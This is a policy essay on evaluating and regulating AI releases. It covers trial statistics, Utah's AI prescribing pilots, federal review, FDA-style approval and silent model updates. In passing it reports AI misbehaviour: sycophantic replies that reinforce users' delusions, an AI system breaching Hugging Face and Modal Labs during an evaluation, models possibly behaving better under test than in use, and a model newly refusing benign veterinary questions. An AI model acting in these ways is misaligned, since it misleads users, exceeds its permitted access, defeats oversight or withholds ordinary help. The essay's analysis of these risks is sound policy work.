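A company that has seen no cases in a trial can also estimate how high the rate might be. The usual method is to find the rate *p* at which a trial of *n* users would have only a 5 percent chance of producing no cases, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the answer is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 3,000 users came to harm, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Among 100 million users, that could mean up to 100,000 cases. The true number might be far lower, or zero,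 but the trial is too small to show that.

To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 users without a case. Vaccine makers have had to run trials on this scale. In 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, which protected infants against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. A handful of them developed a bowel obstruction, too few to distinguish from chance. The maker withdrew the vaccine in 1999 after doctors reported more cases, and later estimates put the risk near 1 in 10,000. The next two rotavirus vaccines licensed in the United States each went through a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

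Diffuse harm may appear as a small change in an average, with no distinct cases to count. Suppose a company gives a new chatbot version to one randomly chosen group, leaves a second group on the old version, and later asks both to fill in a questionnaire about loneliness. The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person. If it is 10 points, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations is half a point. The number of people needed in each group is:

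*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the new version made no difference, chance would produce a false alarm in one trial out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the trial will detect a real shift of this size four times in five. The 2 is there because both groups' averages contain random error. For a shift of 0.05, the formula gives about 6,300 people in each group. Because *d* is squared, detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people, or about 25,000 in each group.

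A half-point rise in loneliness scores can affect many people when a system has many users. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that the loneliest 2.5 percent of people need help. If everyone's score rises by half a point, the share above the same threshold becomes about 2.8 percent. Among 100 million users, that is about 300,000 more people who need help.

Small increases in a problem that already exists are harder still to detect. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial of 3,000 people, about two would show such signs in a given week, too few to tell whether the new version was the cause. If an update raised the rate by a tenth, to 0.077 percent, it would affect 56,000 more people among 800 million users. Detecting that increase reliably would require about 2.35 million people in each group, according to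 the equivalent formula for proportions.

A drug company could not run a trial of that size, but the two groups together would be less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users. The largest AI companies therefore have more difficulty measuring the right thing than finding enough people. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 compared ratings and usage, which would not have been evidence about loneliness or damaged relationships however many users the test included. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured how often sycophancy occurred in live traffic, which was closer to the harm but still described the replies and not what happened to the people who read them. To learn what happened to them, a company has to ask them or find other records of their lives. If only one in ten answers a questionnaire, the company must invite about 126,000 people to get 12,600 responses, and those who respond may differ from those who don't.

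Adding more users cannot make up for a short trial. A million people who use a chatbot for one day produce as many days of use as 2,740 people do in a year, but their data contain no information about the second month of use. To look for cumulative harm such as growing dependence, the company would have to keep some users on the old version for months, and by then it might have replaced both versions.

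### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, a state office decides whether a few medical AI systems can move from one stage of release to the next. In one pilot, due to end on 5 October 2027, the company Nolla Health uses an AI system to issue first-time acne prescriptions to adults without an office visit. The system analyses facial images and structured clinical data, then chooses from pre-approved treatments. It can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

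ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages somewhat differently, with two independent physicians approving every prescription at first, weekly reviews in the middle stage, and later monthly audits of at least 10 percent of prescriptions.

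According to the office, a company can apply to leave full review only after its system and the physicians have agreed in at least 95 percent of cases and the system has missed no "hard stops", the rules that prevent it from treating certain people, such as minors and pregnant patients. The company may propose benchmarks, but the office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. A company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. If a severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach occurs, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

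These conditions are much more specific than any that applied to GPT-4o, but they involve few patients. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 percent, by the rule of three. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could be as high as 0.6 percent. The evidence on hard stops may be even weaker, because it comes only from patients who should be turned away. If there were 10 such patients among the first 100 and the system caught them all, its long-run miss rate could still be as high as about one in four.

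The agreement rate also depends on how the state counts agreement. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases, but in an earlier Utah pilot, the rate varied with the counting method. In that pilot, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the physicians who reviewed the system's recommended renewals agreed with 91 percent of them. But in 97 percent of cases, either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate. If the 95 percent requirement had applied to Doctronic, its system would have met it only by the second count.

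Utah has already tightened one of the conditions Doctronic must meet before physicians review its prescription renewals less strictly. The pilot covers 192 drugs, and physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. At first, Doctronic could move to the later checks after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of fewer than two per drug. Now each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions before that group can advance.

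The pilot has also led to a dispute over who should decide. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a decision to refill a prescription met the standard of care, according to the health law firm Hooper Lundy. The Office of AI Policy declined, finding that the system was operating safely and noting that physicians were still overseeing it. The office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, but it can't start a pilot alone because the agency that regulates the profession must also sign the agreement.

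Utah plans to look for some diffuse effects. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy said in an update accompanying its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had put core safety metrics first and planned to add economic and public health outcomes later, including effects on specific groups of patients. If the later data include a suitable comparison group, they could show whether easier renewals helped people stay on their medicines or led them to skip check-ups they needed.

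The regular reports that the office lists for Nolla cover agreement rates, hard stops, referrals to humans and complaints. These would not reveal every harm that Nolla's prescriptions might cause. For example, Nolla is permitted to prescribe clindamycin, an antibiotic. Even if every prescription suited the patient and physicians agreed with all of them, easier access could increase total antibiotic use and help resistant bacteria spread. A pilot with a few hundred patients is probably too small to affect resistance much, but a national service might not be.

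The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and is expressly not a state endorsement of Nolla. Nolla can change the methods and safety rules in its proposal only if all parties sign an amendment. The agreement relaxes only state rules, so it does not settle whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, a question the law professor Sara Gerke raised with ASCO AI in Oncology.

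### Voluntary federal review before release

The US government has chosen a voluntary approach for the most capable general-purpose models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a review process. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer jointly choose which partners get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

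The 30 days are a maximum and come before the limited release. The order sets no minimum period between the partners' access and general release. It also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or permit. If officials found a serious danger, they could warn the developer and ask for a delay, but the order does not let them impose one. The FDA also has 30 days to examine plans for a first drug trial, but it can forbid the trial.

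The administration had finished the detailed framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents. Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported some details from three unnamed people familiar with the policy. They said the framework dealt with cybersecurity risks, would focus on leading models from US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would exempt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The White House had not yet published the framework, so outsiders could not check what evidence it called for.

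One argument for the exemption is that open-weight models have been less capable than the best US models. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, which makes a check before general release more valuable if the model is capable enough to do serious harm.

The order's review process does not check for diffuse harm. The benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so a model that flattered its users but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review. A flattering model that was good at hacking might qualify, but the order includes no test of how it affects ordinary users.

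### Anthropic's pause

Companies can also pause releases themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the pause will last until Anthropic has improved its filters against misuse. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model internally for research on AI capabilities.

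Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit how fast companies advance. The laws would also provide for embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access to a company as its employees. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Amodei considers stopping AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

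Anthropic's pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes delay a product for safety reasons without a legal order. It is weaker as a check on release, because Anthropic decides when its own filters are good enough. A long pause also becomes expensive, because rivals can release their models and take Anthropic's customers.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme to reduce that disadvantage. A developer whose model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research and development, and other developers pause related work when they learn of the result. They all resume only after analysing the capabilities, taking adequate precautions and meeting safety thresholds. The scheme would spread the burden of stopping, but it needs an evaluation that a model can clearly fail. A test that takes days may reveal a dangerous capability, but a small rise in loneliness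 would take months to measure, and the developers would first have to agree on how large a rise was unacceptable.

Anthropic's pause doesn't address that kind of harm either. Better misuse filters can block requests for help with a cyberattack, but they would do little for a person who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel and gets flattery, because that person isn't misusing the chatbot.

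## Whether medical approval suits AI

A drug company must persuade a regulator that its product is ready, and many people want AI companies to face the same requirement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed this to the US Congress in 2023. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* includes a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported pre-approval of certain AI systems. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for approval on the FDA's model, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys dangerous AI systems and ban the worst of them.

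### Testing joined to a veto

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define it in *An FDA for AI?*, a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step.

Governments often use the power to require tests without the power to block release, or the reverse. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of some powerful models to report test results, but it did not make release depend on them. In mid-2026, after Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. It had not required any tests. Anthropic could not enforce the restriction and shut the models down for weeks, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think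 tank. Cato reports that the government relied on verbal evidence, and calls this a licensing system in disguise. By Carpenter and Ezell's definition it was not approval regulation, because the veto was not based on required tests.

Joining the two powers changes a company's incentives. Suppose that launching a chatbot would bring its maker $100 million, and that the chatbot's value to the public is also $100 million. If the chatbot proves harmful, it will do $1 billion of damage, of which the company will have to pay $200 million. The company gains on average from launching if the probability of harm is below 50 percent, but a regulator who counts all the damage would approve the launch only if the probability were below 10 percent. If the evidence so far suggests 30 percent, a company free to choose would launch. Under approval regulation, it would have to pay for more tests and hope they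 bring the estimate below 10 percent.

Diffuse harm widens this gap. People who don't know that a chatbot has harmed them don't sue, so the company may pay nothing. It would then profit from launching the chatbot even if it knew the chatbot would harm people.

Companies also have to think about their next product. Drug companies earn most from their newest drugs, partly because patents expire. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this gives even a profitable company a strong reason to behave well in front of the regulator. An AI company that depends on each new model to keep its customers would have a similar reason.

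### Six conditions that hold for drugs

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that let approval regulation work in medicine. One is that the regulator can identify the product. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients and apply the findings to the next patient. AI systems differ more from user to user. A deployer can fine-tune a model (train it further on the deployer's own examples) or connect it to new tools, and either may change the risks. A regulator could require companies to freeze a numbered version and approve only that. This might suit a hospital tool that changes once a year, but it would be much harder to do with ChatGPT, where a router that keeps learning chooses which model answers.

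The regulator also has to know which firms to regulate. This is easy at the top of the AI industry. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six US companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Few others can compete because training the most capable models costs so much. But many businesses can build products on those models, and they often lack the expertise, money and inside knowledge to test them as thoroughly as the developer could. Cheaper training methods could also increase the number of developers.

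Risk is harder to measure for AI than for drugs. Drug testers know that many drugs strain the liver, and they have standard ways to detect the damage and estimate how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell find no such established indicators for catastrophic harm from AI, and they consider this perhaps the most important obstacle to approval. Testers can also miss dangers nobody has imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also lead an AI model to behave better during tests than in use, a problem that drugs don't have.

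In late 2026 there was still no agreed way to tell when a model becomes dangerous, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal. The proposal calls for published hazard levels modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a chatbot that made its users lonelier could still be rated at the lowest level.

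Medicine's statistical methods are better suited to diffuse harms such as loneliness than to catastrophes. Researchers can compare people who use different chatbots, as Cheng and colleagues did to study sycophancy, but they can't run a trial in which a few participants suffer a catastrophe. To apply these methods to diffuse harm, a regulator would mainly still need an agreed list of effects to measure and a limit for each.

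Drug testing is also easy to observe, because the FDA, ethics committees, hospitals and often independent statisticians are involved. An AI company can test a model on its own computers without anyone else knowing. The accord is a small step towards outside scrutiny. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. But auditors may hesitate to displease the company that hires them. For the riskiest medical devices, the FDA reviews the evidence itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled partly on bank supervision. That could take a large workforce, since government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

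Official testing can also be hard to observe. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency has authority to set the threshold for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside experts are in a position to catch mistakes. It recommends assessment by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money.

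Regulators also need to be able to see AI development, or a company could avoid them. A company would struggle to sell an unapproved drug widely, because insurers and pharmacists would notice. Training the most capable AI models requires huge data centres, whose owners could report large training runs. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). But an approval decision just before release may come too late. The AI system that breached Hugging Face and Modal Labs did so during an evaluation. Thieves could also copy a rejected model and run it, whereas a drug that fails its trials poses little danger in storage.

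Finally, medicine has professions and institutions that support the regulator. Doctors choose which patients receive a drug, pharmacists check the prescription, and courts can hold both to professional standards. Utah's prescribing pilots could rely on physicians to check an AI system's decisions because those physicians already existed, but no professional checks the advice a chatbot gives someone at home.

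AI in 2026 therefore meets one condition fairly well, that the firms be identifiable, and only for the largest developers. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but they expect experience to remove some of the obstacles. The US law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block most new ones beforehand. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and the law did not require proof that a drug works until 1962.

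### The case for approval

The strongest reason to copy medicine is that approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, studied how the FDA's methods might apply to general-purpose models. Its report, *Safe before sale* (2023), draws on interviews with 20 experts and recommends approval before such models reach the market. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale go further, proposing that certain systems be unlawful by default until the developer shows that they are not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that their purposes are legitimate.

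The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, as it usually is for diffuse harm. Suppose nobody knows whether using a companion chatbot for a year makes people lonelier. Today the company can sell it, and critics have to find the money and data for a study. Under a system like medical approval, the company could not sell the chatbot until it had paid for the study. But approval would protect people from this harm only if the regulator asked about loneliness.

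Approval also gives the regulator information. The FDA can inspect companies' records and facilities, examine trial results and patient data, and in some cases read internal emails. After the GPT-4o update, the public depended on OpenAI's accounts and on what employees told reporters. A regulator with the FDA's powers could have asked for the testers' comments before the launch. The public might still have learned little, since the FDA publishes only a summary of the safety and efficacy evidence after approval.

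A company that needs permission to sell has more reason to cooperate than one that risks a fine. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies often treat fines as a routine annual expense. They could not treat a refusal that way, because the product would earn nothing.

Lastly, a drug company must show that its drug works. AI developers seldom have to show that their systems work, but without evidence of benefit nobody can judge how much harm is acceptable. Suppose a mental-health assistant makes 2 percent of its users worse. A regulator might accept that if the assistant helped 30 percent more people than a waiting list did, but not if it helped no more than the waiting list did. Requiring proof of benefit would also identify ineffective products that do no direct harm but keep people from seeking better help.

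### Objections and replies

Delay is the most obvious drawback. The third phase of drug trials alone can take one to four years. A three-year trial of GPT-4o that began when OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 would end in May 2027. AI companies resist much shorter waits. The May 2026 draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to trusted partners, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows 30. In medicine, patients may suffer while they wait for a product that could have helped them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful AI tools.

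Supporters of approval can reply that the wait should depend on what is at stake. A chatbot that suggests recipes may need no approval, while one that advises on medication may need months of testing. Regulators can also let a product reach more people as evidence arrives, as Utah does. But Carpenter and Ezell find that the cost of approval comes mainly from the experiments rather than the regulator's decision, so a faster agency would not remove most of it. The rules would also need an exception for emergencies such as the GPT-4o rollback, because a review of several weeks would have left people using the worse version.

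A related fear is that developers would move to countries with weaker rules. The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring, because Europe long regulated drugs less strictly than the United States but moved towards the American standard, and the United States did not lower its standard to match Europe's. But models are easier to move across borders than drugs, so approval in one country would protect people less if they could download an unapproved model from another.

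Critics also expect approval to protect large companies from competition. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, relates Hinton's estimate that persuading the FDA about a drug costs roughly a billion dollars. A few AI companies could afford that, but most start-ups could not. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that compliance costs could favour existing firms, and suggests lighter requirements and practical support for smaller companies with fewer users. Lighter requirements work well for diffuse harm, because the total damage from a small effect depends on how many people a system reaches. They work less well when a small company's model could help someone build a weapon.

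Secrecy can favour large firms even without a formal licence. The White House had not published its review framework by mid-October 2026, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Only large companies had read the rules, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A statute could require officials to publish their standards, give reasons and allow appeals. The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval and fears that politicians would use it against disfavoured companies, but considers even that process more predictable than the informal system of 2026.

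A deeper difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure the benefit of a general-purpose system. A blood-pressure drug has one main purpose, whereas ChatGPT drafts letters, writes software and discusses people's marriages, and doing one of these well does not make up for doing another badly. Regulators could avoid this problem by approving particular uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends one approval for the underlying model and, in high-risk areas, another for the product built on it, with health or finance regulators reviewing uses in their own fields. The mental-health assistant could then be tested on whether it relieves distress, even if no one can measure the overall benefit of the underlying model.

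Even then, the regulator has to choose the right evidence. Drug regulators often accept surrogate endpoints, such as tumour size or blood sugar, which stand in for the outcomes patients care about and can be measured sooner. But surrogates can mislead. Doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks. The drugs did so, but in a large trial reported in 1989, patients who took them died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. User satisfaction could be a similarly poor surrogate for a chatbot's benefit. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic replies, so a regulator that accepted satisfaction as proof of benefit might approve the more harmful system.

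AI products also keep changing, and requiring full approval for every update would stop most updates, including improvements to safety. For medical devices, a company can have certain future changes approved in advance under a predetermined change control plan. This helps with changes the company can describe beforehand, but it would not have helped much with the April 2025 update, in which several changes that looked beneficial separately caused trouble together.

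### Antibiotics and opioids

Drug approval is good at showing whether a product helps the person who takes it, but has a worse record on harm that spreads through a population. When regulators assess an antibiotic, they mainly ask whether it cures infected patients and how safe it is for them. But each use also favours bacteria that can survive the drug, and these can infect people who never took it. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (Murray et al., 2022) estimated that drug-resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

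An ordinary trial measures this harm poorly, even if the harm is large. Researchers compare patients who receive a new antibiotic with patients who receive something else. If resistant bacteria spread from one group to the other, both groups do worse and the difference shrinks. If the bacteria spread to people outside the trial, nobody records the harm. An A/B test of a chatbot would have the same weakness if the chatbot harmed people who don't use it, for example by encouraging a user to cut off relatives.

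Regulators still had good reason to approve antibiotics, which save a great many lives. A simple yes or no could not have prevented resistance, because resistance depends on how much of a drug people use over many years. Since 2003 the FDA has required antibiotic labels to advise doctors to prescribe the drugs only for infections that are known or strongly suspected to be bacterial. This advice leaves doctors with the same conflict in each case, because the drug may help their patient while adding to resistance that harms others.

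The FDA can act on population effects when the law and the evidence allow it. In 2005 it withdrew approval for the antibiotic enrofloxacin in poultry because treating flocks was producing resistant bacteria that infected people. The agency had identified the harm by 2000, when it proposed the withdrawal, but the process took another five years.

Prescription opioids show a different weakness in medical approval. The FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in December 1995. The main efficacy trial lasted two weeks, but many patients took the drug for months or years. The FDA also accepted a label from the maker, Purdue, stating that slow absorption was believed to make the drug less likely to be abused. The agency removed that statement in 2001, after reports of widespread abuse.

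From 1999 to 2021, nearly 280,000 people in the United States died of overdoses involving prescription opioids, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Approval was only one of the causes. Purdue marketed OxyContin misleadingly, some doctors prescribed it carelessly, and many of those who died had also taken other drugs. Some of the harm fell outside what approval assessed because it reached people other than the patient, including relatives who found leftover pills and people who bought them on the street. In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended that the FDA consider such effects when it judged opioids, and the agency's 2019 draft guidance included them.

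These cases suggest that an approval body for AI would need explicit authority to consider effects on people who don't use the product, and to limit the total amount or kind of use. If it judged only whether each user benefited, it could approve a companion chatbot that comforted most of its users but gradually caused their friends to see less of them.

### Promises to study a drug after approval

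Approving a product on condition that the company keeps studying it seems well suited to diffuse and cumulative harm, which often takes longer to appear than any trial before release, but medicine's experience with this approach is discouraging. Moore and Furberg (2014), cited by Carpenter and Ezell, examined the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies (31 percent) and had submitted another 8 for the agency to review. The remaining 51 (60 percent) had been neither fulfilled nor submitted.

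The figures cover drugs from one year, and an unfinished study may be late or difficult rather than neglected. They also don't show that any of the drugs was unsafe. Still, they are consistent with the companies' incentives. A company that delays its studies before approval also delays its sales. After approval, it is already selling the drug, and the study can only cost it money or reveal problems with the drug.

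A regulator could restore some of the incentive by making approval expire. The European Union already requires companies to renew approval every year for drugs it approved on incomplete evidence. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health lasts only 12 months. A chatbot's renewal could depend on the company completing a study of long-term users. The threat of expiry would be weaker for a system that hundreds of millions of people depend on, since a regulator might hesitate to withdraw it even if the company had not finished the study.

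### Drugs or devices as the model

Medical devices are a closer match for AI than drugs, partly because some devices are software. The FDA places devices in three classes by risk, with the strictest requirements for Class III. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, only about 2 percent of medical software is in that class. The agency accepts more uncertainty about software than about drugs before approving a sale, but it monitors software continuously afterwards. Developers can get a faster review for a component the FDA has already examined, which would suit products that share an AI model.

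The institute illustrates the process with hypothetical software that guides a robotic arm to take blood. Its developers test it on 50 patients at each of 15 facilities, aiming for 98 percent accuracy. The trial is manageable because the software does one thing and failures are easy to see. But 750 patients are too few to rule out rare injuries, so later monitoring would matter.

Device approval also illustrates the risk of overlooking gradual change. Many devices reach the US market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant entered the market this way in 2005. The company recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years. If a regulator compared each chatbot version only with the previous one, small increases in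 sycophancy could pass every time and add up to a large one. Also comparing each version with a fixed reference would reduce that risk.

The FDA is considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the agency's 2026 discussion paper sorts these devices by how independently they act and how serious an incorrect output would be. The Chamber supports this approach with some refinements. The approach makes sense for a system that could order the wrong treatment, but neither measure depends on the number of users. A tool that only offers information and makes mild errors would score low on both, even if 100 million people used it every day.

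Device regulation also depends on the maker stating what a device is for. The benefits office's adviser has a stated purpose, and a regulator could test how often it discourages eligible people from applying. ChatGPT has no such purpose when a person asks it about a quarrel, and no health or finance regulator would have reviewed that use. Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's scheme, only the approval of the underlying model would apply, so its tests would have to cover how the model handles quarrels.

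## How released systems change and what outsiders can see

An assessment or approval covers a system as it was when someone tested it. The provider may later change any part of it, and outsiders often can't tell which version they are using or whether the published tests apply to that version.

### What a provider can change

A provider can retrain the model, alter the components around it, or run it differently. Each kind of change could affect an AI benefits adviser like the one in the earlier hypothetical example:

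| Part | What the provider might do | Possible effect on the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training sets | Train the model further or replace it with a smaller one | Any answer may change, even on subjects the new training did not cover |
| System instructions | Tell the model to be brief | It leaves out exceptions that would help a claimant |
| Filters | Block more conversations about self-harm | It cuts off someone who mentions depression in a disability claim |
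| Routing | Send short questions to a cheaper model | A short question about a complicated case gets a worse answer |
| Retrieval | Change how the system searches its documents | It applies the rules for couples to someone who lives alone |
| Tools | Let the model submit forms | A wrong answer becomes a wrong application |
| Memory | Keep details from earlier conversations | It assumes that a claimant still has a job they have lost |
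| Numerical precision | Store or calculate the weights with fewer digits to save money | Where two words were almost equally likely, it may choose the other one |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that only some of these changes affect the weights, but current rules concentrate on the model. Changes to other parts of a system can have large effects. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, received a version with altered system instructions. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

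The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Many businesses use models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model. Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not, so a business may get different replies from the same GPT-5 model on the two services.

Sometimes a provider changes a system's behaviour without knowing it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised the figure to 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least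 one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault made a shortcut for finding the most likely next words sometimes drop the most likely one. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this fault with an earlier workaround, then exposed it by removing the workaround in August.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users noticed it, but their reports were hard to interpret because the faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic could not have warned deployers through a changelog at the time because it did not yet know what had changed.

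### Changes in users and surroundings

A system's answers can become wrong even if the provider changes nothing. Parliament may amend the benefit rules, or claimants may start asking about a new payment that the office's test cases don't cover. Claimants may also learn from one another which wording gets a favourable answer. None of this would appear in the provider's release notes, so the office has to watch for these changes itself.

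Changes of this kind are hard to separate from changes in the system. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeatedly asked chatbots to score US presidents' actions in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For four of the model configurations, scores 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. That was less than the gap of 0.67 to 0.88 points between those configurations and other models on the same day. Some of the apparent drift was noise, because a chatbot may score the same item differently when asked twice, and the order of the items also varied. The approaching election may explain some of the rest.

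### Changed behaviour under the same name

Software that uses a model through an API specifies the model by name. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer model at any time. Others refer to a snapshot, a single version that the provider promises not to change.

The clearest case of a model's behaviour reversing while its name stayed the same involved gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that OpenAI says points to the version of GPT-5 in use in ChatGPT. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested it in early October 2025 and compared the results with a benchmark run from mid-August. In both tests, another AI model played a trusting user who might be manic or drawn to conspiracy theories, and talked to the chatbot for 20 turns. GPT-5 graded the replies. Over the same 14 opening prompts, the August version showed about ten times as much negative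 behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting help. By October, positive behaviour clearly outweighed negative.

An update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October is a more likely cause of the reversal than a difference in method. Fourteen prompts is a small sample, and different researchers ran the August test, but GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two tests. OpenAI made the update to improve the model's replies to people in distress, and described it in detail later that month. The change was for the better, but anyone who relied on the August results in October would have been wrong about the system in use.

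Kirgis and colleagues also found that results from testing a model through the API may not match how the chatbot behaves for its users. On a score that adds up negative behaviours, weighted by strength, GPT-4o averaged 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored slightly lower through the API, at 1.95, than in ChatGPT, at 2.26. An assessor therefore can't apply one standard correction to API results.

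Snapshots should be more stable. Anthropic says in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently in August 2026 than it had seven weeks earlier under the same fixed name. The study measured how much the model's answers to moral dilemmas depended on irrelevant details. The effect of option order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of reversing the verb in the question stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing two questions about veterinary dilemmas, and at the "low" effort setting it began answering without reasoning first.

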